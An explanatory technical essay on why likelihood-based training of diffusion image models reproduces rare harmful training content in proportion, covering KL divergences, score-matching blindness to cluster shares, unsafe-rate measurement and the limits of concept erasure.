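# Why Likelihood Training Does Not Remove Rare Harmful Content from Diffusion Image Models

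## How diffusion image models learn, and what counts as rare harmful content

A diffusion image model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. With well-known models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, a user types a description, called the prompt, and the model produces an image to match. Developers train such models on millions or billions of captioned images, many of them from the web. Collections of that size contain some violent, sexual or hateful pictures, and the trained models can produce such pictures too.

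During training, the network receives noisy copies of the images, and its parameters change until it predicts the noise well. Nothing in this procedure refers to harm. Whether the model learns harmful content that makes up only a small fraction of the images depends on what the training objective measures.

### Training and sampling

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the training method that later image models adapt. In each training step, the program randomly picks an image from the training set and one of 1,000 noise levels. It scales the pixel values down and adds Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve), so that the image looks untouched at the lowest level and almost nothing of it remains at the highest. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and estimates the noise.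 The denoising loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added, and the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. At high noise levels, the original can't be recovered because many different images could have produced the same noisy one, so the estimate with the lowest expected error amounts to a weighted average over all of them.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters for 100,000 training steps of 256 images each, or about three passes over a training set of 8 million images. A violent image is as likely to be selected as a photograph of a teapot, and the same formula scores the model's estimate for both.

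To make the model follow text, developers also give the network each image's caption. A text encoder, often a separate network that stays fixed during training, turns the caption into numbers, and the image network learns which noise to subtract from a picture with that caption. Many models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes one such model, a version of Flux small enough for phones.

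Generation starts from pure noise, so there is no original image to recover. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of that estimate and (in Ho and colleagues' version) adds a little fresh noise, and the cycle repeats at the next lower noise level. Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds per image, and Friedrich and colleagues ran 50. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different image each time unless the user reuses the seed, the number that fixes the random draws. A developer or user can also use guidance, which alters the estimate during these rounds to push the image toward or away from some condition, such as a closer match with the prompt.

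Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between the noise and the image. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (Zheng and Lan, 2026) shows that this prediction converts exactly into a noise prediction.

### A landscape with two hills

An image of a given size is a list of pixel values, so it corresponds to a point in a very high-dimensional space. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the training images as draws from an unknown data distribution over that space. The trained model also has a distribution, and every image it generates is a draw from that distribution. A distribution's density is high where images are concentrated and low where they are sparse. A mode is a high-density cluster of similar images.

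Likelihood is the probability density a model assigns to images, and maximum-likelihood training raises it on the training images. The exact likelihood of a diffusion model is hard to compute, so Ho and colleagues start from the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood, and reweight its terms to get the denoising loss.

The score is the gradient of the log density. At each point in the space, it points in the direction in which density rises fastest. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (2024) explains that a network estimating the added noise also estimates the score of the noisy image distribution, up to a known factor. Sampling uses the scores to move random noise toward regions where training images are dense. Zheng and Lan show that if the scores are exact at every noise level, the generated images follow the data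 distribution exactly. A real network only approximates the scores, and experiments are needed to determine how well it does so for rare images.

For the argument about harm, we can simplify the space of images to a line with two hills on it. The large hill holds the common, harmless images, which make up 99 percent of the total. The small hill, some way off, holds the harmful ones. We call the harmful share of the training data h and the harmful share of the model's output g. Here h is 0.01, and a model that matched the data perfectly would also have a g of 0.01.

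Suppose a model reproduces the large hill but assigns zero density where the small one should be. This model does badly on one standard measure and well on another. The first measure, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average, over the data, of the log ratio of data density to model density. One data point in a hundred lies on the small hill, where this ratio is infinite, so the average is infinite too. Lai and colleagues prove that minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising likelihood. They call its effect mode covering, because the model has to put some probability wherever there are data. Coverage is the extent to which a model does this.

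The reverse KL divergence is the average, over the model's own samples, of the log ratio of model density to data density. The flattened model never produces a sample where the small hill should be, so the omission does not enter the average. Its reverse divergence is roughly 0.01, compared with 0 for a perfect copy, because the large hill is about 1 percent too high. A model that copies both hills but also invents a few images unlike anything in the data has an infinite reverse divergence, though its forward divergence can be tiny.

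### Three meanings of "rare"

Harmful content can be rare in the training set, in the model's output across all prompts, or in its output for one prompt.

The fraction of training images that are harmful, h, measures how rare harmful content is in the training set. In the main training set of Friedrich and colleagues, h was about 1.2 percent, as measured by their primary classifier.

How often a model produces harmful images depends as much on what people ask for as on the model, so a claim that it "rarely" does so is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts. The usual measure is the unsafe rate, the percentage of generated images that a named classifier flags on a named set of prompts. The model that Friedrich and colleagues trained on that data had an unsafe rate of 0.9 percent on harmless prompts and 22.8 percent on adversarial ones (prompts that aim at unsafe images). Nine-tenths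 of their test prompts were adversarial, so the overall rate was 20.6 percent. If nine-tenths had been harmless instead, the same model's overall rate would have been about 3 percent.

For a single prompt, the rarity of harmful content depends on the share of seeds that produce it. Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, using a model whose training data contained no flagged images. For 57 percent of the prompts, none of the 16 images was unsafe, and for 2 percent, all of them were. The remaining 40 percent or so produced unsafe images for only some seeds, so a tester who tried each prompt once would have passed many of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues raise the same problem for text in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They argue that safety tests concentrate on finding bad inputs and neglect randomness in the response, and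 that a system answering billions of queries a day will eventually produce even its rarest outputs.

Content that is rare in the training set is not necessarily rare among a model's outputs for a given prompt. A kind of image that makes up one in 100,000 training images may still be what the model usually produces when a prompt describes it.

### Suppression and removal

A developer who suppresses harmful images makes a model produce them less often but leaves it able to make them. Removal would mean that no prompt or other way of running the model could produce them.

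Concept erasure is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) meant to stop a model from depicting a chosen concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer generation away from the concept but leave the underlying knowledge in place from methods that make the concept itself unlikely under the model. The ordinary test, asking the edited model for the concept, does not separate the two. If a tester asks for a dog and gets a coherent picture of something else, that is only weak evidence that the model has lost the concept, because diffusion models also return coherent pictures for strings of random letters. Researchers who search for the right input have often recovered concepts that seemed erased.

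The word "removal" can also refer to training data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), it means deleting certain images and training a new model from scratch. The deleted images then have no influence on the new model's parameters, but this doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce similar images. A model that was never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him, because generative models combine and extend what their training data contain. Developers therefore have to test whether deleting data has taken an ability away.

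Even removal in the strong sense is a matter of degree. The model of Ho and colleagues builds an image through steps of Gaussian noise. A Gaussian density is never zero, so every possible image has some density under the model, however small. In practice, a harmful image counts as removed if no one could get the model to produce it with a realistic amount of effort.

### What a measured rate can show

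"Harmful" images are those that a classifier flags when it applies a written policy. The policy that Friedrich and colleagues used for their figures has nine categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, weapons, self-harm and disasters. Many lawful images fall into these categories. The law separately defines illegal material, such as sexual images of children or intimate images published without consent. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally train or test on such material, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that any model does or does not produce it.

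Classifiers also give very different unsafe rates for the same images. Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them over the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard, their primary classifier, flagged 1.21 percent and LlamaGuard-3 flagged 12.76 percent, with the other two in between. Strictness alone doesn't explain the gap, and no single conversion factor would correct it, because the order reverses on generated images. When a model was trained without any image that LlavaGuard had flagged, LlavaGuard still flagged 16.6 percent of its output, while LlamaGuard-3 flagged only 9.2 percent. Across all four classifiers, the range was 9.2 to 19.3 percent. The unsafe rate that remains after developers delete every flagged training image is called the residual unsafe rate. All four classifiers did produce the same ranking of the models trained on the full-size dataset, with the filtered model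 lowest. A comparison between two models under one classifier is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

False alarms are another problem, and they make up a larger share of the flagged images as harmful images get rarer. If a model produces one harmful image in 10,000 and a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless images, a run of 10,000 images will produce about 100 false alarms and one correct flag. Friedrich and colleagues regard the rate of roughly 1 percent that they measured on harmless prompts as noise from such false alarms.

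Suppose, though, that the classifier never errs, and that a tester generates 10,000 images and finds none harmful. If the true rate is p and the images are independent draws, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after n clean samples is about 3/n. A service that generates a million images a day could therefore still produce about 300 harmful ones daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need 3 million clean images. If the classifier misses half of the harmful images, every bound doubles.

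The bound holds only for the mix of prompts in the test. Ten thousand images from 10,000 different prompts include only one image per prompt, so they barely constrain the harmful rate for any single prompt. Even 16 clean images from one prompt are compatible with a harmful share of up to 17 percent. For language models, Angell and colleagues found a method that needs fewer samples. They sample from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and then correct for the difference. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

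## Why the denoising loss rewards covering the whole training set

The denoising loss measures how well a network estimates noise, but it also bears on how often the network's images show violence. The squared errors add up to a bound on the likelihood of the training images, and the average log-likelihood differs from the forward KL divergence only by its sign and a constant. These links let us calculate, for the example with two hills, how much a model is penalized for leaving out the small, harmful one.

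### From squared errors to a bound on likelihood

If the clean image behind a noisy one were known, the next, slightly less noisy image in the generation process would follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean. The clean image is unknown during generation, so the model uses its own estimate in the same formula, which gives a second Gaussian. The ELBO subtracts the KL divergence between these two Gaussians at every step (Shi and Titsias, 2025, *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*). Its other terms, at the two ends of the chain, depend very little on the network.

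The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Here the means differ only because one contains the clean image and the other contains the estimate, so the term for each step comes to

½ × (SNR after the step − SNR before the step) × (squared error of the estimated image).

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the square of the factor that scales the image divided by the variance of the noise.

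Most networks estimate the noise instead of the image. A noisy image is a fixed mixture of the two, so either estimate determines the other, and the squared error of the image equals the squared error of the noise divided by the SNR. The weight on the noise error at each step is then the relative change in SNR, which approaches the change in the logarithm of the SNR as the steps become very small. The ELBO therefore weights squared noise errors evenly across the logarithm of the SNR. For example, noise levels with an SNR between 100 and 10 have the same total weight as those between 1 and 0.1.

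The average negative log-likelihood equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the data. Training can't change that entropy, so raising the ELBO lowers an upper bound on the forward KL.

### A bound on the divergence itself

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, reach the same result through the score. They treat noise as something that enters an image continuously, from time 0 (clean) to time T (pure noise), at a rate b(t)². Their main theorem is

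forward KL ≤ ½ ∫ b(t)² × E‖true score − network's score‖² dt + constant,

where E is the average over noisy training images. The constant is the KL divergence between fully noised data and the pure noise from which sampling starts. It is close to zero, and the network has no influence on it.

The proof compares whole paths from noise to image, not just the finished images. An image is part of its path, so the divergence between two processes' images can't exceed the divergence between their paths. A standard result on random processes then turns the divergence between the paths into the sum of squared score differences above.

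The true score of the noisy data is unknown, but the training program added the noise, so it can compute the direction from each noisy image back to the training image underneath. The true score is the average of these directions over all the training images that could lie behind the noisy one, and a network that minimises squared error learns such averages. The loss on the computable directions therefore differs from the loss on the true score only by a constant, so both have the same best solution. Up to scale, the computable direction is the added noise with its sign reversed, so learning to predict it is equivalent to learning to predict the noise, as the denoising loss requires.

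Zheng and Lan's derivation shows when the bound becomes exact. If we gradually add noise to both the data and the model's images, the two distributions grow more alike until their divergence is zero. The starting divergence therefore equals the sum of the decreases along the way, and each decrease is ½ b(t)² times the average squared difference between the two scores. This argument requires the network's outputs to be the scores of an actual noised distribution. Song and colleagues prove equality under that condition (provided the distribution also ends in the right kind of pure noise) and add that trained networks rarely satisfy it.

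The weighted score loss is at least the forward KL minus a constant. If a model assigns zero probability density to the small peak in the training distribution, the forward KL is infinite, so the loss is too. Even if the bound is loose, a model with a finite loss must therefore assign some density wherever training images lie.

The theorem covers samplers that add fresh random noise at each step but not deterministic samplers, a limitation Song and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, however, whenever changing the weighting lowered the bound, the likelihood under a deterministic sampler also improved.

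### How developers weight the noise levels

Song and colleagues call b(t)² the likelihood weighting. Developers usually prefer other weights because they give better-looking images. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, the likelihood weighting, combined with a technique to reduce random variation in the loss, improved one standard model from 3.04 to 2.83 bits per dimension. This is the number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each colour value, so lower is better. But the model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is also better when lower, rose from 3.98 to 6.03. Song and colleagues saw no obvious difference when they compared the images by eye.

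Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the losses in common use differ from the ELBO only in how much weight they give each noise level. Their formulas give the following weights for three of them, scaled to equal 1 where image and noise are equally strong:

| Loss | SNR 100 (little noise) | SNR 1 | SNR 0.01 (heavy noise) |
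|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise prediction, cosine schedule | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Flow matching | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The cosine schedule is a rule for how often training uses each noise level.

Kingma and Gao prove that if the weight never falls as the noise increases, the loss is still an ELBO, but for noisy copies of the training images. If the weight is zero below some noise level and constant above it, the loss includes only the denoising steps from pure noise down to that level, so it is the ELBO for training images that already carry that much noise. Any weight that never falls as the noise increases is a sum of weights like this one, so the loss is an average of ELBOs for images with different amounts of noise. This changes little for harmful content, because if 1.21 percent of the training images are harmful, 1.21 percent of the noisy copies come from harmful images, and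 a model still lowers its loss by representing them in that proportion.

Flow matching meets the condition, as does v-prediction with the cosine schedule. Noise prediction with the cosine schedule, which Kingma and Gao describe as the most popular choice at the time, doesn't, because its weight rises until image and noise are equally strong and then falls. Where the weight falls, the sum contains steps with a negative sign, so the loss is no longer an average of likelihood bounds. Good images don't seem to require a falling weight. When Kingma and Gao replaced the weight with one that rises throughout, the FID of a model of 64-pixel images improved from 1.85 to 1.68. Their proofs also apply to latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, with the compressed image in place of the pixels.

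Kingma and Gao's result does not explain why training on noisy copies should help a model that has to produce clean images. Shi and Titsias interpret the same losses by imagining a series of models in which a perfect decoder replaces the network below some noise level. The higher this noise level is, the higher the ELBO is on average. The usual reweighted losses are weighted sums of these improved bounds. As before, this requires that the weight not fall as the noise increases.

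Shi and Titsias tested the idea on masked diffusion models, which hide parts of an image instead of adding Gaussian noise. The plain ELBO gave an FID of 6.84, the flow-matching weight gave 3.43, and the noise-prediction weight, which breaks the condition, gave 11.14. These results measure average image quality on a standard dataset, so they don't show which weighting reproduces rare content best. The improved bounds also belong to models that need a perfect decoder, which nobody can build, so those models can't generate images. Still, the theory establishes that a large family of practical losses are bounds on the log-likelihood of clean images.

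The weights do affect how strongly training corrects the *share* of a rare mode. On the small hill, the score is the same whether the hill holds 1 percent of all images or one in a million, because a constant factor disappears when we take the gradient of a logarithm. At low noise, a network can therefore estimate every score perfectly and still have the wrong share. The share affects the scores only when there is enough noise for the hills to overlap, because the best estimate then depends on how likely each hill is to be the source. A wrong share therefore increases the loss only at those noise levels, and halving their weight halves that increase.

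### Why every positive weighting has the same optimum

With unlimited capacity, a network could give any output for each noisy image and noise level, regardless of its other outputs. The total loss would then split into separate losses, one for each noisy image at each noise level, and the network would minimize each by predicting the average of the noise that could have produced that image. Multiplying one of these losses by 0.2 or 10 changes its contribution to the total but not the prediction that minimizes it. Zheng and Lan make this point to justify custom weights. It fails only if some noise level has a weight of zero, because the network's output there then has no effect on the loss.

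At this common optimum, all scores are exact and g equals h. With a finite training set, the model would reproduce the training images, each as often as it appears in the set.

Real networks use the same parameters for all images and noise levels, so a change that reduces one error often increases another. The loss's weights on the noise levels then determine which errors remain after training. A loss that isn't exactly a likelihood bound can therefore leave different errors, but its ideal solution still generates the same share of harmful images.

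### The cost of leaving out a rare mode

To isolate the effect of the share, suppose that the two hills don't overlap and that the model copies the shape of each one perfectly. Only the sizes can be wrong: harmful images make up a fraction h of the data and g of the output. Everywhere on the small hill, the ratio of data density to model density is h/g, and everywhere on the large hill, it is (1 − h)/(1 − g). The average log ratio over the data is

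forward KL = h ln(h/g) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − g)).

The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The reverse KL is g ln(g/h) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − h)). For h = 1.21 percent, the share that LlavaGuard flagged in the data of Friedrich and colleagues, the two formulas give these values per image:

| Harmful share of output (g) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
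|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.0875 | 0.1759 |
| 1.21% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.121% | 0.0170 | 0.0082 |
| 0.01% | 0.0461 | 0.0116 |
| One in a million | 0.102 | 0.0122 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0122 |

The forward KL is zero only when g equals h, and it grows as g moves away from h in either direction. A model that produces ten times too many or ten times too few harmful images does worse than one that matches the training data. Likelihood training therefore never rewards leaving harmful images out or producing more than their share.

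The forward KL grows slowly as the model's share g falls below the correct share h. The natural scale for a proportion is its log-odds, ln(g/(1 − g)), and on this scale the slope of the forward KL is g − h. Once g is far below h, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 × h nats, which is 0.028 nats when h is 1.21 percent and 0.0000023 nats when h is one in a million. If content makes up one in a million training images and the model produces it only once in a billion, a thousand times too rarely, the forward KL is about 0.0000059 nats per image.

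These amounts are tiny beside the likelihood of a whole image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, note that image log-likelihoods can reach magnitudes of a thousand. The best results of Song and colleagues are 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.76 on ImageNet photographs of the same size. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so these results correspond to about 6,000 and 8,000 nats per image. Researchers usually report such figures to two decimal places, and a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is 21 nats. Cutting the harmful share from 1.21 percent to one in a million would change the figure by about a two-hundredth of that. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the bound lay 0.05 to 0.13 bits per dimension above the measured value, or roughly 100 to 280 nats. A developer who watches the overall loss therefore has practically no chance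 of noticing whether a model has learned very rare content in the right proportion.

The average is small mainly because few images contribute to it. If a model's share of harmful images is a thousand times too low, the log-likelihood of each one falls by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. It would fall much further if the model had never learned what such images look like. If it fell by, say, 500 nats for each harmful image, the average loss would rise by about 6 nats per image with h at 1.21 percent, far more than any finite entry in the table, but by only 0.0005 nats with h at one in a million. Training thus puts more pressure on a model to learn what harmful images look like than to produce them at the right rate, and both pressures shrink in proportion to h.

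Li and Malik (2018) argue in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that maximum likelihood guarantees that every mode survives. This is correct, but the guarantee is weak because it requires only that the density be positive. A model that produces a certain kind of image once in a billion attempts satisfies it. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models produce each kind of image in close to the right proportion.

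### What reverse KL would do instead

If a model drops the harmful hill completely, the reverse KL is −ln(1 − h), or 0.0122 nats when h is 1.21 percent. Developers might therefore hope that training with the reverse KL would remove harmful images from a model's output. They already use it for other purposes, such as compressing a slow model into one that needs only a few steps.

But 0.0122 is still more than zero, so the reverse KL does penalize omission, though only slightly. Its minimum is also at g = h. Its slope goes to negative infinity as g approaches zero, so adding a trace of harmful content to a model that has none would lower the divergence slightly.

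In practice, a model trained with the reverse KL might lose a rare mode and fail to recover it, even though recovery would lower its loss. The slope of the reverse KL with respect to the log-odds of g is g(1 − g) times the difference between the log-odds of g and h. When g is one in a million and h is again 1.21 percent, this slope is about 1,300 times weaker than the forward KL's.

*CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of a model that can represent only one of several separate modes. If the model copies a mode of weight π perfectly, its reverse KL is −ln π, so the best choice is to keep the heaviest mode and lose the others, whether or not its images are harmful. If 99 percent of the images were harmless, the model would keep the harmless mode. If 60 percent were harmful, it would keep the harmful mode, because its reverse KL would be 0.51 nats instead of 0.92.

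Even a large weight doesn't guarantee that a mode survives. If the model copies a mode imperfectly, the formula of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues adds the copying error, so the mode's total penalty is this error minus ln π, where π is the mode's weight. For a harmful mode with a weight of 1.21 percent, −ln π is 4.41, and for the harmless mode it is 0.0122. If a model could copy the harmful images 5 nats more accurately than the harmless ones, it would therefore keep the harmful images rather than the harmless ones. A difference of 5 nats is small for images with log-likelihoods in the thousands.

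Real datasets have many small modes, and most of them are harmless, such as images of an unusual musical instrument, a little-known style of dress, or a rarely photographed medical condition. A rule that discards low-weight modes would discard these along with similarly rare harmful images, and it would keep any common harmful category. Li and Malik object to training that drops modes because the developer has no control over which ones the model drops.

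### Is "mode covering" to blame for harmful output?

For a model with enough capacity, the harmful share at the optimum comes from the data, not from maximum likelihood's reputed mode covering. The forward KL and the reverse KL are both zero only when the model matches the data, and the same is true of every member of the wider family of divergences that Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019) study in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*. If harmful images make up 1.21 percent of the data, all of these objectives are minimized when harmful images also make up 1.21 percent of the model's output. Switching from one of these divergences to another therefore doesn't remove the harmful content.

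Zhang, Bird and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of seven clusters arranged in a circle. A sufficiently powerful network trained with reverse KL reproduced all seven, even though reverse KL has a reputation for collapsing onto one mode. To achieve this, they had to blur the data and the model's output heavily at the start of training, so that distant clusters could influence the model, and reduce the blur as training went on. For handwritten digits, they first trained with forward KL to prevent the model from collapsing. The two objectives share an optimum, but it is harder to reach with reverse KL.

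With limited capacity, the objectives do lead to different models. Zheng and colleagues argue that the forward KL forces a model that can't fit everything to spread its density too widely, which may make its images blurry. They propose fine-tuning the model with an objective that contrasts real images with ones the model generates. They prove that with unlimited capacity, the optimum of this objective is also the data distribution.

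A model can spread its density widely and still produce almost no harmful images, as an extreme case shows. Place the large hill at 0 and the small one, with 1 percent of the images, at 10, and give each a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the model can represent only a single bell curve. As Zhang, Bird and colleagues explain, minimising the forward KL then gives the curve the same mean and variance as the data. Here the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. Almost exactly 1 percent of the data lie beyond 7, where the small hill is, but only about one in two million of the model's samples do. The region between 3 and 7 contains 0.13 percent of the data but 2 percent of the model's samples. Although forward KL is called mode-covering, this model produces harmful images about 20,000 times less often than they appear in the data, and most of its excess output resembles neither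 hill.

The bell curve example helps separate two effects that are both called "mode covering". A model with low capacity, like the bell curve, covers the gaps between modes, which damages quality. Real image models have far more capacity and can reproduce the modes themselves, as any model that fits the data well will do, whichever divergence the developer chose. As models improve, the share of harmful images they generate should therefore get closer to the share in their training data.

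The choice of divergence matters more than this when a developer removes every harmful image, so that h is zero, but the model still produces a few. The forward KL then reduces to −ln(1 − g), so the penalty for a model whose output is 1.21 percent harmful is only 0.0122 nats per image. The reverse KL would be infinite. The ideal model under the forward KL would still produce no harmful images, but the penalty for producing some is now as small as the penalty for omitting them was under the reverse KL. Likelihood training therefore penalizes a model without limit for leaving out what is in the data, but only slightly for producing small amounts of what isn't.

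## How well diffusion models reproduce rare content in practice

An ideal model would produce harmful images as often as they occur in its training data. Real models only approximate this, and can produce a rare kind of image too often, too seldom, or render it badly. The last two errors might keep some harmful images out of the output by accident, so developers need to know how large these errors are and whether users can get around them.

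### Why scores can hide the proportions

As in the example with two hills, the scores of clean data hardly depend on how much of the data each cluster holds when the clusters are well separated. Zhang, Barber and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) with two distributions on a line. Each consists of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5 and 5. The left curve holds 20 percent of the data in one distribution and 80 percent in the other.

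These distributions are very different, but their scores are almost identical where nearly all the data lie. At 0, halfway between the peaks, the two scores differ by 6. At 4, close to the right-hand peak, they differ by less than a quadrillionth. Only about three data points in a million lie within half a unit of 0, so the squared difference between the scores, averaged over the data, is almost zero. Zhang, Barber and colleagues also prove that if the clusters don't overlap at all, this average is exactly zero, whatever share of the data each one holds. A method that compares only the scores of clean data then can't detect a wrong share, however much data it has.

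Zhang, Barber and colleagues trained a network on four separate clusters that held 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the data. Ordinary score matching on clean data gave a KL divergence of 3.52 between the data and the learned density. The divergence fell to 0.17 when they mixed a broad Gaussian into the data to fill the gaps between clusters, then subtracted it after training.

### How noise makes the proportions learnable

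Diffusion training also fills the gaps between clusters, because it adds noise until they overlap. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to data from the two bell curves, and get a noisy value of 0. The clean value was probably near −5 or near 5. If the right curve holds 80 percent of the data, it is four times as likely to be the source, and the best estimate of the clean value is about 2.9. If the shares are reversed, the best estimate is about −2.9. Noisy values near 0 are common at this noise level, so a network that has learned the wrong shares makes large errors on many training examples. During generation, these noise levels also largely determine which cluster an image will belong to, and the later steps only fill in its details.

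*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple statistical model in which each data point follows one of two linear relationships and the share following each is unknown. With enough data, training that combines all noise levels estimates the shares as accurately as maximum likelihood does. At any single noise level, however, the training signal for the shares approaches zero as the two groups move apart.

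Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, measure how strongly the diffusion loss responds to a wrong share. For every wrong share, they divide the extra loss it causes by the square of the error. The smallest of these ratios is their sensitivity index, so by definition

(error in the share)² ≤ score loss / sensitivity index.

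A model with a low loss must have nearly the right share when the index is high, but its share can be badly wrong when the index is low.

Adding noise to data can't create information about the shares, but Dennehy and colleagues explain how it can still help a network learn them. The noisy samples are less informative, but the score of their distribution can vary more with the shares than the score of the clean data does, and the network learns the score. They prove that, under certain conditions, for any mixture of two clusters, an estimator with access only to imprecise measurements of the clean score has a worst-case squared error at least twice as large as the best achievable with the score at a suitable noise level.

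For two bell-shaped clusters whose centres are 9 standard deviations apart, they calculate an index of at least 0.37, regardless of the clusters' shares or the number of dimensions. The squared error in the share is then at most about 2.7 times the loss. (A figure caption in the paper gives the index as 0.27 instead.)

Dennehy and colleagues also tested real networks on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40 percent of which were ones. The proportions of the generated digits had a relative error of 1 percent. They then changed the noise schedule, which sets how much time the process spends at each noise level, so that the index fell by a factor of ten. The relative error rose to 31 percent, yet the digits looked as good as before.

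Dennehy and colleagues ran a similar test on bell-shaped clusters using the exact scores, which ruled out network error. Schedules with a lower index still reproduced each cluster's share less accurately, because they made the result more sensitive to errors from dividing a continuous process into only 100 steps. The shape of each cluster remained accurate. Many developers use fewer steps or altered schedules to speed up generation, and Dennehy and colleagues warn that this could make some kinds of image more common than they should be without any visible loss of quality. A developer who checks a faster sampler only for image quality could therefore miss a change in the share of harmful images.

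These results are much less reassuring about rare clusters than about common ones. The sampling experiments used shares of 40 and 60 percent, and the guarantee limits the absolute error in the share. With an index of 0.37 and a loss of 0.0001, the share could be wrong by 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the 1.21 percent of the data that Friedrich and colleagues found harmful. Dennehy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the index for unequal clusters, but a factor in it shrinks rapidly as clusters get rarer. For a cluster with 1 percent of the data, when the candidate shares run from 1 to 99 percent, this factor is below one ten-billionth. The calculated index is far above the proven bound, but it doesn't establish that a network will learn the difference between shares of one in a million and one in a billion.

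The earlier example shows why rarity makes learning harder. If the left curve holds 1 percent of the data instead of 0.1 percent, the best estimate at a noisy value of 0 changes by only about 0.09, compared with 5.8 for shares of 20 and 80 percent. Noise lets the network learn the share, but the training signal is still weak for a rare cluster.

### Correct samples from an incorrect density

*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) finds that blindness persists in diffusion models whose networks output a log density, up to a constant, at every noise level. Training adjusts the slope of this output to match the score. The log density can still be wrong by a different amount on each cluster, because at low noise the slopes between clusters hardly affect the loss.

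Researchers trained diffusion models that estimate probability density on mixtures of 40 bell-shaped clusters, then tested the densities by using them to infer how much noise each sample contained. With ordinary training, the error rose from 9.2 in 8 dimensions to 384 in 128 dimensions. An additional training objective kept it near 4.4. But the ordinary models' samples were about as good in most cases, and better in 128 dimensions. There, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real samples was 1.99 with ordinary training and 3.54 with the additional objective.

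This test also penalizes a wrong constant at any noise level, so it doesn't measure cluster shares alone. An experiment by OuYang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They combined the densities of two models, and the combination gave the wrong proportions after ordinary training and much better ones after training with the additional objective. All of their tests were small, and none used images.

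The two papers' results are compatible because a normal sampler passes through the noise levels at which clusters overlap, so it can generate the right proportions even if the learned density at the lowest noise level is wrong. To estimate what share of a model's output is harmful, a tester should therefore count generated images instead of calculating the share from a learned density.

*DIMCIM* (2025) roughly checks whether image models reproduce the proportions in their data. It compares how often an attribute appears in generated images when the prompt doesn't ask for it with how often it appears in CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. Bowls, for example, are usually ceramic and seldom wooden in both. Across all object-attribute pairs, the correlation is 0.85. The models clearly reproduce much of the imbalance in their data, but a correlation doesn't show that the shares are equal,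 and the attributes are everyday ones, far more common than one in a million.

### Why older models drew rare subjects badly

A model could produce rare images at the right rate and still draw them badly. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, tested this in Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from a public collection of about 2 billion. They generated 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and used a classifier to check whether each image showed the intended class. They also counted how often each class name appeared in the collection's captions.

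The classifier's accuracy was high on generated images of common classes, but it recognised only about half of the images from the rarest quarter of classes. Pay phones and oxygen masks were among the failures. The same classifier is right about 88 percent of the time on real photographs, so its own mistakes explain only part of the shortfall.

These classes had fewer than 10,000 mentions in the captions, but many had thousands. Samuel and colleagues were puzzled that thousands of examples weren't enough. They favored the explanation that the model had learned to draw a rare subject from only a small part of the range of possible starting noise, so a random seed would usually fall outside that part. Another possibility was that the common classes had overwritten the rare ones during training.

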